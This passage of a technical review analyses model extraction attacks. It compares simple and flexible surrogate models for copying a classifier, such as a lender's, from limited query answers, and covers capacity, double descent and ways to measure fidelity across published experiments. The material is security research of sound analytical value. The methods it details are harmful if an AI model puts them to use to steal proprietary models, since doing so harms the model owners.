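| 500 | 91.9% | 69.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.0% | 84.0% |
| 2,790 | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| 5,000 | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.9% | 97.5% |

The crossover budget is the query budget above which the more flexible surrogate has higher fidelity. Here it is the difference in capacity divided by twice the difference in approximation error, 279/(2 × 0.05) = 2,790. With 500 labels, the simple surrogate is already close to its maximum fidelity. Another 9,500 labels would add only two points to its fidelity, but 28.5 points to the flexible surrogate's.

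The crossover budget is sensitive to the shape of the lender's boundary. If the boundary bends less, so that logistic regression's approximation error is 3%, the crossover rises from 2,790 to 6,975 labels.

Neither surrogate can represent the target exactly in this example, so the slower rate may apply. If the estimation error is ½√(d/n), fidelity at 500 labels drops to 83.8% for the simple surrogate and 60.3% for the flexible one. The simple surrogate is still ahead at 10,000 labels, by 91.7% to 90.3%, and the flexible one overtakes it at about 16,200.

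That is probably too pessimistic for surrogates with approximation errors this small. A version of the intermediate bound without its logarithms, ½√(τd/n) + d/(2n), puts the crossover at about 3,130 labels. All of these calculations treat worst-case bounds as forecasts and use the same constant for both surrogates. They show how the crossover changes with capacity and approximation error, but an attacker couldn't use them to predict the crossover for a real lender.

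### The argument for simple surrogates

The case for choosing the simple surrogate on a small budget has four premises:

1. The attacker has few labels relative to the capacity of the flexible surrogate.
2. The flexible class contains many surrogates that match all of these labels but differ on other inputs.
3. Training doesn't reliably produce one that is close to the target.
4. The simple surrogate loses less through its higher approximation error than it gains through its lower estimation error.

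Premise 4 is the conclusion written as an inequality, and the others are reasons to expect the gain in estimation to be large.

Whether a given number of labels is small depends on the surrogate's capacity. In the example, 500 labels amount to about 24 per unit of capacity for logistic regression but fewer than two for the flexible surrogate. The premise that labels are few is plausible for an attacker whom the provider limits to hundreds of queries. It fails for attackers like Sanyal and colleagues, who could send millions.

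The safest of the four premises is that a flexible class contains many surrogates with a perfect fit. Ben-David and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which deep networks fitted their training data almost perfectly even when the labels were completely random. If a network can fit any labelling of the 500 applicants and one more, then one parameter setting matches all 500 answers and accepts the extra applicant, and another matches all 500 and rejects that applicant. But this premise is about which networks exist, and the attacker will use only those that training produces.

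The standard rates can't show that training produces a bad surrogate. A network with 203,000 parameters has a VC dimension d far above 500, so an upper bound of order d/n guarantees nothing with n = 500 labels, but the surrogate could still have high fidelity. Hanneke cites a lower bound by which any learning algorithm needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) labels to reach a disagreement of ε with 99% confidence. This shows that 500 labels are too few for some targets, but those targets are constructed to be difficult, and a lender's classifier may be very different. The premise that training produces a bad surrogate therefore needs experimental support, and the main objection to the argument is to this premise.

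The simple surrogate's approximation error, the error caused by its rigidity, depends on the lender's model. If the lender uses logistic regression, this error is zero and a flexible surrogate has no advantage at any budget. If the lender approves people for whom exactly one of two features is high, a flat boundary will misclassify a large share of applicants. An attacker can roughly estimate the error from the training answers. A logistic regression that misclassifies 30 of the 500 applicants probably has an approximation error of 6% or slightly more, since its weights were fitted to those applicants.

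### Why counting parameters misleads

The main objection to this argument is that the number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity, because it doesn't reliably indicate the risk of overfitting. The rule "repays if sin(ωx) is positive" has a single parameter, ω, yet its VC dimension is infinite, because a large enough ω can make the wave fit any labelling of suitably chosen incomes. A network with 203,000 parameters, however, may not overfit 500 answers badly. It may behave as if it had only a few parameters, because its training procedure reaches only a small part of what the network could represent. What a model can fit given its training procedure is usually called its effective capacity.

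*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that test error can fall again as an overfitting model gains more parameters. Test error first followed the traditional U-shaped curve, falling as the model gained parameters and then rising as it started to overfit. It peaked near the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model can just match every training label, and fell again beyond it. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

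One experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits to train a model that adds up N random wave-shaped functions of the image, fitting only the coefficients of the sum. When several sets of coefficients matched the training labels equally well, the experiment used the set with the smallest sum of squares. With N = 10,000, as many functions as training images, the model had no predictive ability. With more functions, its accuracy passed the best reached with N below 10,000, and a model with infinitely many functions did better than every finite N.

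Belkin and colleagues explain this by the range of perfect fits available. At the threshold, a model can match the labels in essentially one way, which may require very large coefficients. A larger model can match them in many ways, some much smoother, and the smallest-norm rule selects a smooth one. When they fitted ten points on a line, a model with 40 random functions needed coefficients with a (rescaled) norm of about 695, while one with 4,000 functions needed a norm of only 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve. They also give a mathematical version of the claim for noiseless data, which applies when the labels come from a deterministic target.

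This weakens the premise that training doesn't reliably produce a good copy, and it changes which of the loan attacker's surrogates looks most at risk. For a classifier with two classes, the threshold is where the number of parameters roughly equals the number of labels. The small network has 705 parameters and the attacker has 500 labels, so it is close to the peak, while the deep network is far beyond it. The small network could therefore be the worst copy of the three, and either logistic regression or the deep network the best. However, regularisation can flatten or hide the peak, and Belkin and colleagues measured error on true labels, with thousands of training examples.

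*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that double descent doesn't mean bigger models are always better. The second descent depends on the training procedure's preference for smooth solutions and on whether that preference suits the problem. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) adds that test error can fall while variance, the part of the error that comes from differences between training runs, is still rising. An attacker who sees fidelity improve with surrogate size therefore can't conclude that separately trained surrogates make more similar predictions.

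A model can also match noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. This happens when the model departs from a smooth curve only very close to the wrong labels. Belkin and colleagues cite experiments in which networks gave near-optimal test results after fitting heavily corrupted data. A surrogate that matches every answer therefore need not disagree with the classifier elsewhere. Benign overfitting matters for extraction mainly if the lender flips some answers as a defence.

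The premise that very many surrogates fit may fail when their weights are small. Peter Bartlett proved in 1998 that a network's error can depend on the size of its weights rather than their number. Suppose the absolute values of the weights at each unit of a two-layer network add up to at most A. Its error on new inputs then exceeds an estimate from the training data by at most about A³√(ln p / n), where p is the number of features and n the number of labels, however many units it has. Networks with small weights can produce only gentle boundaries, so fewer of them match the classifier's answers by a wide margin, and those that do can differ less. With 20 features and 500 labels, the extra term is about 8% for A = 1 but 62% for A = 2, before including constant factors. The bound explains how a large network could copy well, but it would rarely guarantee a good copy from 500 labels.

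Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, derived a bound of this type for extraction itself. They treat wide networks as approximately linear in their parameters, a simplification known as the neural tangent kernel. Their limit on the disagreement between surrogate and target has three parts:

- the share of training inputs on which the surrogate's score for the target's class leads by no more than a chosen margin
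- a penalty that grows with how far training moved the target's outputs from their starting values, as measured by the kernel
- a term for chance, which shrinks as 1/√n

This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters either. A target is harder to copy if it learned a more complex function. But Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with the target's architecture, starting values, training inputs and full probabilities, and the loan attacker has none of these. With 500 labels at 95% confidence, the chance term alone is at least 18%, so the bound can't guarantee a fidelity above 82%.

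Finally, gradient training may favor simple solutions even without an explicit penalty on complexity. This is clearest in a linear model whose weights all start at zero. Each training step adds multiples of the queried inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction about which the queries carry no information. If many flat boundaries separate the two classes, gradient training of logistic regression approaches the one with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest queried applicant. Belkin and colleagues describe a similar preference for small norms in deep networks as a conjecture. If it holds, training is far from a random draw among the networks that match the answers, which again counts against the premise that training can't be relied on.

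The result of the illustrative example depends heavily on the flexible surrogate's capacity of 300, which was an assumed effective capacity rather than a parameter count. If training reduces the effective capacity to 60, the flexible surrogate reaches 93.0% fidelity with 500 labels and beats the simple one's 91.9%. The two surrogates break even at an effective capacity of 71. Anyone arguing for simple surrogates therefore has to show, with measured comparisons, that the flexible surrogate's effective capacity stays high when it is trained on few labels.

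A large network biased toward smooth boundaries still faces the trade-off. It acts like a simple surrogate, so the bias helps only if the target's boundary is smooth. Simpler surrogates plausibly copy better on small query budgets if "simpler" means lower effective capacity, but the claim is often wrong if it means fewer parameters. Even before the attacker sends any queries, pretraining also changes which boundaries the network is biased toward.

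### When a linear surrogate overfits

Even logistic regression can overfit when there are more features than labels. Suppose another lender uses 50 features and the attacker has only 30 answers. To match them, the attacker needs weights w and a constant b such that w·xᵢ + b is positive for every applicant the lender accepts and negative for every applicant it rejects. A stricter requirement is that w·xᵢ + b equals 1 for accepted applicants and −1 for rejected ones, which gives 30 equations in 51 unknowns. If the applicants are in general position, meaning that no applicant's features are a weighted average of the others' (with negative weights allowed), these equations have a solution whatever the answers are. A flat boundary can therefore produce all 2³⁰ labellings, more than a billion, so a perfect fit to the 30 answers is no evidence that the lender's boundary is flat.

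With 20 features, a flat boundary can produce every labelling of 21 applicants in general position, exactly half of the labellings of 42, and a tiny fraction of the labellings of 500. If logistic regression matches all 500 of the lender's answers, the lender's boundary is very probably close to flat on applicants like those queried.

In Gaikwad's census task, surrogates trained on 50 answers, fewer than the 68 features, disagreed with the target on 19.2% of people. The target was itself a logistic regression, so the approximation error was zero and all of the disagreement was estimation error. It was still far lower than the error implied by the VC rate, so even with this few labels, training did much better than an arbitrary choice among the boundaries that fit the answers.

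Regularisation is one remedy. A penalty on large weights rules out boundaries that fit the answers only by balancing large positive weights against large negative ones, which lowers effective capacity without removing features. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights also sets many of them to exactly zero, so it selects features during training.

The attacker can also select features beforehand. A surrogate with five features has a VC dimension of 6, which suits 30 answers much better, though its approximation error will rise if the lender relies on a dropped feature. An attacker who searches for the five features that best fit the answers can overfit in the search itself, because picking one of the 2,118,760 ways to choose five features out of 50 takes about 21 bits of information, and 30 hard labels supply at most 30 bits. An attacker who already knows that lenders look mainly at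 income, debt and payment history can choose features without using any labels.

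## When a surrogate counts as reliable

Someone who calls a simple surrogate more reliable than a flexible one could mean any of four things:

- Average fidelity: it agrees with the target on more inputs, averaged over many training runs and many random sets of queries.
- Consistency: its fidelity varies less from one training run or set of queries to the next.
- Checkability: the attacker can estimate its fidelity correctly.
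- Relevance: it agrees with the target on the inputs that matter for the attacker's purpose.

The trade-off between approximation and estimation error concerns only average fidelity, and a surrogate can do well by one standard of reliability and badly by another. In an extreme case, a surrogate that returns "repays" for every applicant captures nothing about how the lender decides, yet it is perfectly consistent, and the attacker can easily estimate its fidelity by counting how often the lender returns "repays".

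### Average fidelity against consistency

Suppose an attacker could repeat the whole attack on the loan classifier five times, with 500 new queries each time. The figures below are invented.

| Surrogate | Fidelity in the five attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 91%, 90%, 92%, 91%, 91% | 91% |
| Flexible | 96%, 97%, 95%, 96%, 76% | 92% |

The flexible surrogate is better on average, but it produces a poor copy in one attack out of five. A real attacker gets only one attempt, so the simple surrogate is safer if they need a fidelity of at least 90%. An attacker who could recognise a poor copy and retrain would do better with the flexible one.

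Failed training runs can distort an average taken over only a few runs. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. In one attack that used no real data, all three training runs with 1,375 queries produced a surrogate that predicted a single class for every input, and the average fidelity was 28.4%. In a rerun with ten random seeds, three of the ten surrogates failed this way and the average was 50.7%, so the three-run average had been more than 20 points too low.

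With half as many queries, the ten-run average was 47.2%. The average was 3.5 points higher with the larger budget, but the standard deviation was also higher, at 21.0 points compared with 14.6. With so much variation, ten runs are too few to show that either difference was more than chance.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is more consistent than a deep network. Its loss has a single minimum, so retraining on the same 500 answers gives the same surrogate. A deep network's fidelity varies with the randomness of training as well as the choice of queries. But logistic regression can still copy the classifier poorly, because any approximation error recurs in every run.

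### What checking costs

Holding out answers for testing leaves the attacker fewer for training. In the earlier illustrative example, where the simple surrogate had a capacity of 21 and the flexible one 300, holding out 100 of the 500 answers would lower the simple surrogate's fidelity from 91.9% to 91.4% and the flexible surrogate's from 69.0% to 61.5%. Testing therefore reduces fidelity less for a surrogate that needs few labels. The attacker can retrain on all 500 answers after the test, but then has no held-out answers left to test the final surrogate.

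In their review of attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting any validation set labelled by the target towards the query budget, and cite *Army of Thieves* (2023) as an example. Their own experiments on CIFAR-10 classifiers used 5,000 validation inputs on top of the stated budget, so an attack listed at 1,000 queries needed 6,000 answers. They also used the validation scores to choose training settings, which an attacker limited to 1,000 answers could not have done.

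Small test sets also give imprecise results. Suppose the attacker holds out 50 random queries and the surrogate matches 45 of the answers. The measured fidelity is 90%, but a different 50 applicants could easily have given 86% or 94%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. With p for the measured fidelity and m for the number of held-out queries, the usual textbook interval is

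p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/m)

This interval works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. As *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains, it shrinks to zero width when every trial succeeds. A surrogate that matched all 50 answers would appear to have a fidelity of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

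[p + z²/(2m) ± z √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

The interval runs from about 79% to 96% for 45 matches out of 50, and from about 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50. It is not centred on the measured share, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this helps to stop it from extending past 100%.

### Choosing between surrogates

An interval this wide makes it hard to choose between surrogates by testing them. Suppose the simple surrogate matches 45 of the 50 answers and the flexible one matches 42. The flexible surrogate's interval runs from about 71% to 92%, so the two intervals overlap heavily.

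Because both surrogates are tested on the same 50 applicants, the attacker can compare them more precisely by looking only at applicants on whom exactly one surrogate matches the target. If there are seven such applicants, the simple surrogate might match the target on five. A split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time if the two surrogates were equally good. Narrowing the interval to two points either side of 90% would take about 860 held-out queries, more than the whole budget.

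An attacker can detect a badly overfitted surrogate by testing it on 50 held-out queries. In the illustrative example, two surrogates trained on the other 450 answers would be expected to match the classifier on about 46 and 33 of the 50, and random variation would rarely hide a gap that large. Fifty queries are too few to distinguish surrogates that differ by only a few percentage points.

Choosing the best of many surrogates by their scores on the same held-out answers also tends to overstate its fidelity. If ten surrogates each have a true fidelity of 90% and make independent mistakes, the best will match about 48 of the 50 answers on average. An attacker who reports that score will claim about 96%.

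Cross-validation uses the answers more efficiently because each one is used for both training and testing. The attacker divides the 500 answers into ten groups of 50, trains a surrogate on nine groups and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. If the surrogates match 450 of the 500 answers, the Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 92%. This interval is somewhat too narrow because the ten surrogates share most of their training data, so their results aren't independent.

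The cross-validated score estimates how well the training procedure does on average with 450 answers, but the attacker trains the final surrogate on all 500. The score is a good guide to the final copy when training gives consistent results. If training occasionally fails, though, the final copy may be one of the failures, and the attacker can't tell that from the average.

Cross-validation also assumes that the queries resemble the inputs on which the attacker will use the surrogate. Random queries from the right population do, but many attackers choose their queries. *Army of Thieves* starts with a random batch, trains several surrogates on it and then sends inputs on which they disagree, because these are likely to be difficult. Suppose half of the 500 queries are random and half are difficult, and in cross-validation the surrogate matches the classifier on 94% of the random queries and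 70% of the difficult ones. The overall score is 82%, although the surrogate's fidelity on ordinary applicants is about 94%.

Chosen queries can also make the score too high. Oliynyk and colleagues tested a method that sends an image together with a slightly altered version of it. If the two are put in different groups, the surrogate may be tested on a near-copy of an image it trained on. Keeping each pair in the same group prevents this. To correct for the excess of difficult inputs, the attacker can train on all kinds of queries but score the surrogate only on the random ones. This removes most of the bias but leaves fewer answers for estimating the score.

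### Testing on the wrong inputs

Even a very large test set won't help if the attacker's inputs come from the wrong population. Oliynyk and colleagues compared the fidelity an attacker would measure on their own 5,000 validation images with the fidelity on 10,000 real CIFAR-10 test images. The attacker's images came either from an image generator or from CINIC-10, a data set of photographs with the same ten classes. The surrogate was always a pretrained ResNet-18.

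| Attacker's images | Target | Queries | Fidelity on validation set | Fidelity on real test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 1,000 | 88.7% | 65.9% |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 45,000 | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, pretrained | 5,000 | 96.5% | 72.1% |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, pretrained | 20,000 | 97.1% | 69.2% |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 1,000 | 66.3% | 68.8% |
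| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 45,000 | 76.0% | 87.8% |

With 1,000 artificial images and the SimpleNet target, the attacker would overestimate fidelity by almost 23 points. The 95% confidence interval around the validation score extends less than a point either side, which is too narrow to cover this error. The interval accounts for chance in which inputs the attacker drew, but not for drawing them from the wrong source.

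With CINIC-10, the attacker would instead underestimate the surrogate, by 2.5 points with 1,000 queries and by almost 12 with 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute both errors to difficulty, because the artificial images were easier to classify than CIFAR-10 and the CINIC-10 photographs were harder. Such errors may lead an attacker to waste queries on improving a surrogate they underestimate, or to rely on a bad copy they overestimate.

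The validation scores didn't reliably show which attack had worked better. Against the pretrained target, going from 5,000 to 20,000 artificial images raised validation fidelity slightly but lowered real fidelity by three points. With 45,000 artificial images, the validation scores ranked the three targets in the reverse order of the real scores, placing the pretrained ResNet-34 first although its copy had the lowest real fidelity.

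For the loan attacker, a few real applications therefore test the surrogate better than thousands of made-up ones. Fifty real applications usually give an estimate within about ten percentage points of how often the surrogate actually agrees with the classifier. An attacker with only made-up applications can't tell how far off their estimate is, or in which direction.

### Rare classes and the inputs that matter

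Fidelity can also mislead when one class is rare. Suppose the lender has a second classifier that flags 2% of applications as suspected fraud. A surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it on 98% of applications. As *GraphIP-Bench* states, a surrogate that always predicts one class has a fidelity equal to that class's share of the target's predictions.

A surrogate that has learned something about the flags can have lower overall fidelity than this one. Out of 1,000 applications, the target flags 20. The surrogate flags 15 of these and 25 that the target does not, so the two disagree on 30 applications and the surrogate's fidelity is 97%.

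The remedy is to measure agreement separately for each class:

agreement for class c = (inputs that both models put in class c) / (inputs that the target puts in class c)

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Agreement on flagged inputs | Agreement on other inputs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 98% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Flags 40 of 1,000 | 97% | 75% | 97.4% | 86.2% |

An attacker who wants to know what triggers a flag should also check how many of the surrogate's flags are right. Here only 15 of the 40 flags are right, but the high agreement on other inputs hides this.

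Imbalance can bias a comparison towards simple surrogates, because the simplest possible surrogate, which never flags an application, already scores 98%. Imbalance also means that checking a surrogate takes more queries. Fifty random queries would contain one flagged application on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. Even using all 500 queries for testing would yield only about ten flagged applications. If the surrogate matched eight of those ten, the Wilson interval for its agreement on flagged applications would run from 49% to 94%.

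The inputs on which a surrogate must be accurate may not all belong to one class. For example, a broker who wants to get borderline applicants accepted has little use for a surrogate that is right only about the obvious cases. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn that a surrogate with high fidelity on ordinary test data can still miss whole branches of a tree. They prefer that researchers who claim to have recovered the target's full function also test on inputs drawn uniformly from the input space.

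Uniform inputs would be the wrong test for an attacker who wants to copy only part of a target's behaviour. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copied image models that had been adapted to a specialised task, such as classifying indoor scenes. Even a near-perfect copy behaved more like its target on images from that task than on unrelated ones, which matters little to someone who wants only the specialised skill. Oliynyk and colleagues' review also recommends judging such attackers on data relevant to the part they want to copy. It cites an experiment in which surrogates that had to copy only some of the classes scored higher with the same query budget.

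Relevance also depends on what the attacker wants to learn. Baltz and colleagues point to fairwashing, where someone presents a fair-looking explanation of an unfair model. The explanation can have high fidelity and still mislead people about how the model treats them.

### What researchers should report

Many published studies are hard to use for judging copies because they don't report fidelity. Of the 44 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues compiled for their experiments, only 18 report it. In their review, they recommend reporting fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy and the target's accuracy, since the surrogate's accuracy means little without the target's. They also ask researchers to leave standard test sets unmodified so that others can compare results.

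Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity at every query budget, which they call an "anytime fidelity curve", and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. They also ask for separate results for each kind of record and model, since an average can hide large differences.

A curve of fidelity against query budget is especially important for comparing simple and flexible surrogates, because a result at one budget can't reveal a crossover. In the illustrative example, the simple surrogate has higher fidelity at 500 queries and the flexible one at 10,000, so a paper that tested only one of those budgets would miss the change. The simple surrogate needs 1,050 queries to reach 93% fidelity, while the flexible one needs 2,500. The flexible one reaches 95% with 3,750 queries, but the simple one can't reach it with any number of queries.

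## Experiments that vary the surrogate's complexity

When a small surrogate copies a target better than a large one, its low capacity is only one possible reason. The small surrogate may have a form that suits the target, as a flat boundary does when the lender uses logistic regression. Or it may be easier to train, while the large one learns less than it could have from the same answers. Only the capacity explanation supports a general rule that simple surrogates are better when the query budget is small. The three explanations predict different results, so experiments can in principle distinguish them.

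| Why the large surrogate does worse | Its agreement with the queried answers | With many more labels | With a different target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much capacity for the number of labels | High | It catches up and may overtake | The crossover budget moves |
| A form that suits the target badly | High or low | It may never catch up | The order can reverse at every budget |
| Poor training | Low | It may stay behind | It stays behind until the training improves |

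### ResNet-18 against ResNet-34

Oliynyk and colleagues attacked their three CIFAR-10 classifiers, which all returned hard labels, with surrogates of three sizes. One target was a SimpleNet with about 5 million parameters. The other two were ResNet-34s with about 21 million parameters each, one of them pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The surrogates were a SimpleNet trained from scratch, a pretrained ResNet-34 and a pretrained ResNet-18, which has a similar design to ResNet-34 but about half as many parameters. The table shows the fidelity of the two ResNet surrogates when the attacker queried CIFAR-10 photographs.

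| Target | Surrogate | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | ResNet-18 | 81.3% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| SimpleNet | ResNet-34 | 80.0% | 86.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 87.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 95.4% |
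| ResNet-34, pretrained | ResNet-34 | 81.8% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 96.8% |

The ResNet-18 surrogate copied all three targets better than the ResNet-34 surrogate with 1,000 queries, but ResNet-34 was the better copy by 45,000. The change came between 1,000 and 5,000 queries for the pretrained target, between 10,000 and 20,000 for the SimpleNet target, and between 20,000 and 45,000 for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch.

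This pattern is consistent with a capacity effect, but some of the differences are tiny. Each figure comes from 10,000 test images, so the choice of images could shift the difference between two surrogates that score near 80% by about a point. At 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 led by 0.2 points for the SimpleNet target and 0.1 for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, so chance could easily explain both leads. Randomness in training adds uncertainty too. The researchers trained 180 surrogates per target, which equals the number of combinations of three image sources, three architectures, four ways of choosing queries and five budgets. Each figure therefore seems to come from a single run, and the paper reports no measure of spread.

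They also ran the comparison with CINIC-10 photographs and with artificial images, giving nine combinations of target and image source at each budget. These additional results make it less likely that the overall pattern is due to chance.

| Queries | Combinations in which ResNet-18 had higher fidelity | ResNet-34's average lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 of 9 | −0.9 |
| 5,000 | 7 of 9 | −0.8 |
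| 10,000 | 4 of 9 | +0.6 |
| 20,000 | 2 of 9 | +1.1 |
| 45,000 | 0 of 9 | +1.0 |

The nine combinations share the same three targets, so they aren't independent tests. Still, chance would rarely make ResNet-18's advantage shrink this regularly as the budget grows.

ResNet-34 won twice at 1,000 queries, both times with CINIC-10. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that harder images need a more complex surrogate, and that attackers should match the surrogate to their data rather than to the target's size. But when the target was SimpleNet, ResNet-18 was still ahead with 10,000 CINIC-10 photographs, so image difficulty can't fully explain which surrogate does better.

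They also suggest choosing an architecture by training it on the original task with true labels and seeing how well it does. An attacker with a public set of labelled photographs could do this without any queries. The loan attacker would need records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid.

Choosing the smaller ResNet helped modestly. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, its fidelity was on average two points higher than the larger one's, whereas going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries raised its fidelity by about six points. Even ResNet-18 has more than 10,000 parameters for each of the 1,000 labels. The experiment therefore compares two very flexible surrogates and offers little guidance on how a logistic regression would do.

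The comparison also doesn't fully separate capacity from ease of training. The published tables give scores on test and validation images but not on the training images, so readers can't tell whether ResNet-34 matched the 1,000 answers but generalised badly, or failed to match them. Badly chosen settings are a less likely cause, because the researchers tuned them on validation images.

### Why the smallest network did worst

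SimpleNet's results seem to contradict the case for small surrogates. SimpleNet had the fewest parameters of the three surrogates, but with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries its fidelity was only 48% to 51%, more than 30 points below ResNet-18's for every target. With 45,000 queries, the gap was 1.1 to 5.1 points.

Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that SimpleNet's capacity is too limited for CIFAR-10. This might explain the small gap at 45,000 queries, but not the large one at 1,000. When the target is also a SimpleNet, the surrogate could match it exactly, so its approximation error is zero. Yet the two still disagreed on 49.6% of test images after 1,000 queries and on 9.4% after 45,000, so 1,000 labels weren't enough for training to find a good copy.

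A more likely explanation is that SimpleNet started from random parameters, while both ResNet surrogates were pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size. That would require pretraining SimpleNet as well, or training the ResNet surrogates from scratch.

An experiment on split federated learning helps separate the effect of a surrogate's size from that of its starting point. In this setting, several participants train a network together. Each participant runs the first layers, and a central server keeps the rest, so a dishonest participant already has part of the target and tries to copy the remainder. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) tested such attacks on VGG-11, an 11-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with about 92% accuracy. The server returned no predictions, so in the simplest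 attack the participant trained a surrogate on photographs labelled with their true classes.

As a baseline, the researchers ignored the known layers and trained a whole VGG-11 from scratch. Its fidelity was almost the same as SimpleNet's with the same number of labelled photographs.

| Labelled photographs | SimpleNet, from scratch | VGG-11, from scratch | ResNet-18, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
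| 1,000 | 48.2–51.0% | 50.6% | 81.3–82.7% |
| 5,000 | 71.5–73.6% | 72.6% | 87.4–88.9% |

The VGG-11 figures come from different targets and from true labels, so the close match is partly coincidence. But the match fits the view that SimpleNet did badly because it was trained from scratch, rather than because of its size. Other training methods can do better with the same number of labels, as Jagielski and colleagues did with soft labels.

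Li and colleagues then used the target's own early layers as starting values and trained on the same 1,000 photographs. Fidelity was 71.8% when the last eight layers were unknown, 94.8% when the last five were, and 99.3% when only the last two were. The surrogate had the same architecture each time, so its number of parameters can't explain why fidelity ranged from 50.6% to 99.3%. Good starting values can lower a surrogate's effective capacity because training tends to stay near them. In this experiment they were also the correct values, which an attacker who sees only classes doesn't have.

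The same researchers tried surrogates that were longer, shorter, wider or thinner than the target. These moderate changes in size made little difference to performance in four of the five attacks. The fifth attack, which trains the surrogate to reproduce the target's gradients (how the loss would change if the input changed slightly), failed when the architectures differed. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer small surrogates or large ones.

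### Comparisons with plentiful answers

Oliynyk and colleagues list 13 papers that varied the surrogate's architecture, and report that most recommend a surrogate at least as complex as the target. They cite three in which more complex surrogates sometimes did worse: *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), *QUDA* (2023) and *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024). These three are weak support for using simple surrogates when queries are few, because Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison of attacks lists *QUDA* with 100,000 queries and the label-diversity attack with 20 million.

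A much larger drop appears in work by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, who collected 910 publicly available image classifiers and tried to copy 389 of them. Their attacker received full probabilities for half of the target's training images, which for CIFAR-10 means 25,000 queries. The usual surrogate was a ResNet-18. When the researchers replaced it with WRN-50, a larger and more complex network, the surrogates' accuracy fell on all three data sets they tested:

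- by an average of 5.8% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers
- by 29.0% on CIFAR-10
- by 47.3% on CIFAR-100

These figures are for accuracy, but fidelity probably fell too, because the two were almost perfectly correlated across the 389 targets with a ResNet-18 surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger surrogates don't improve the attack. With tens of thousands of soft labels, overfitting is a doubtful explanation for such a large loss, and poor training is at least as plausible. The paper describes training ResNet-18 for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, at a fixed learning rate. If they trained WRN-50 the same way, it may have needed much longer. Knowing how closely WRN-50 matched the queried answers would help to distinguish poor training from overfitting.

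ResNet-18 surrogates did worse against more accurate targets, with a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100. The larger WRN-50 surrogate did not help, which also counts against the explanation that ResNet-18 was simply too small to copy the best targets.

Zhang and colleagues contradict *Knockoff Nets* (2019), which found that a more complex surrogate could improve the attack. They point out that, on a data set of bird photographs, *Knockoff Nets* fine-tuned both the target and the surrogate from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining might also explain the disagreement about size, if large networks do well when they start from useful features but badly after brief training from scratch. Neither paper tests this directly.

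*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which the smaller surrogate failed. The attack needs no real images. It adjusts random noise until the surrogate outputs a chosen set of class probabilities, then sends the result to the target, which returns its own probabilities. The surrogate trains on the target's probabilities and then helps to generate the next batch. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy for every pairing of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

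| Target | Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | 82.5% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 62.7% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | 80.8% | 93.2% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the 62.7% to the difference in size and advise attackers to choose a surrogate at least as large as the target. One poor result out of eight is weak evidence for that rule. The smaller surrogate was slightly more accurate than the larger one on SVHN when the target was ResNet-34, and it was more accurate on CIFAR-10 when the target was ResNet-18.

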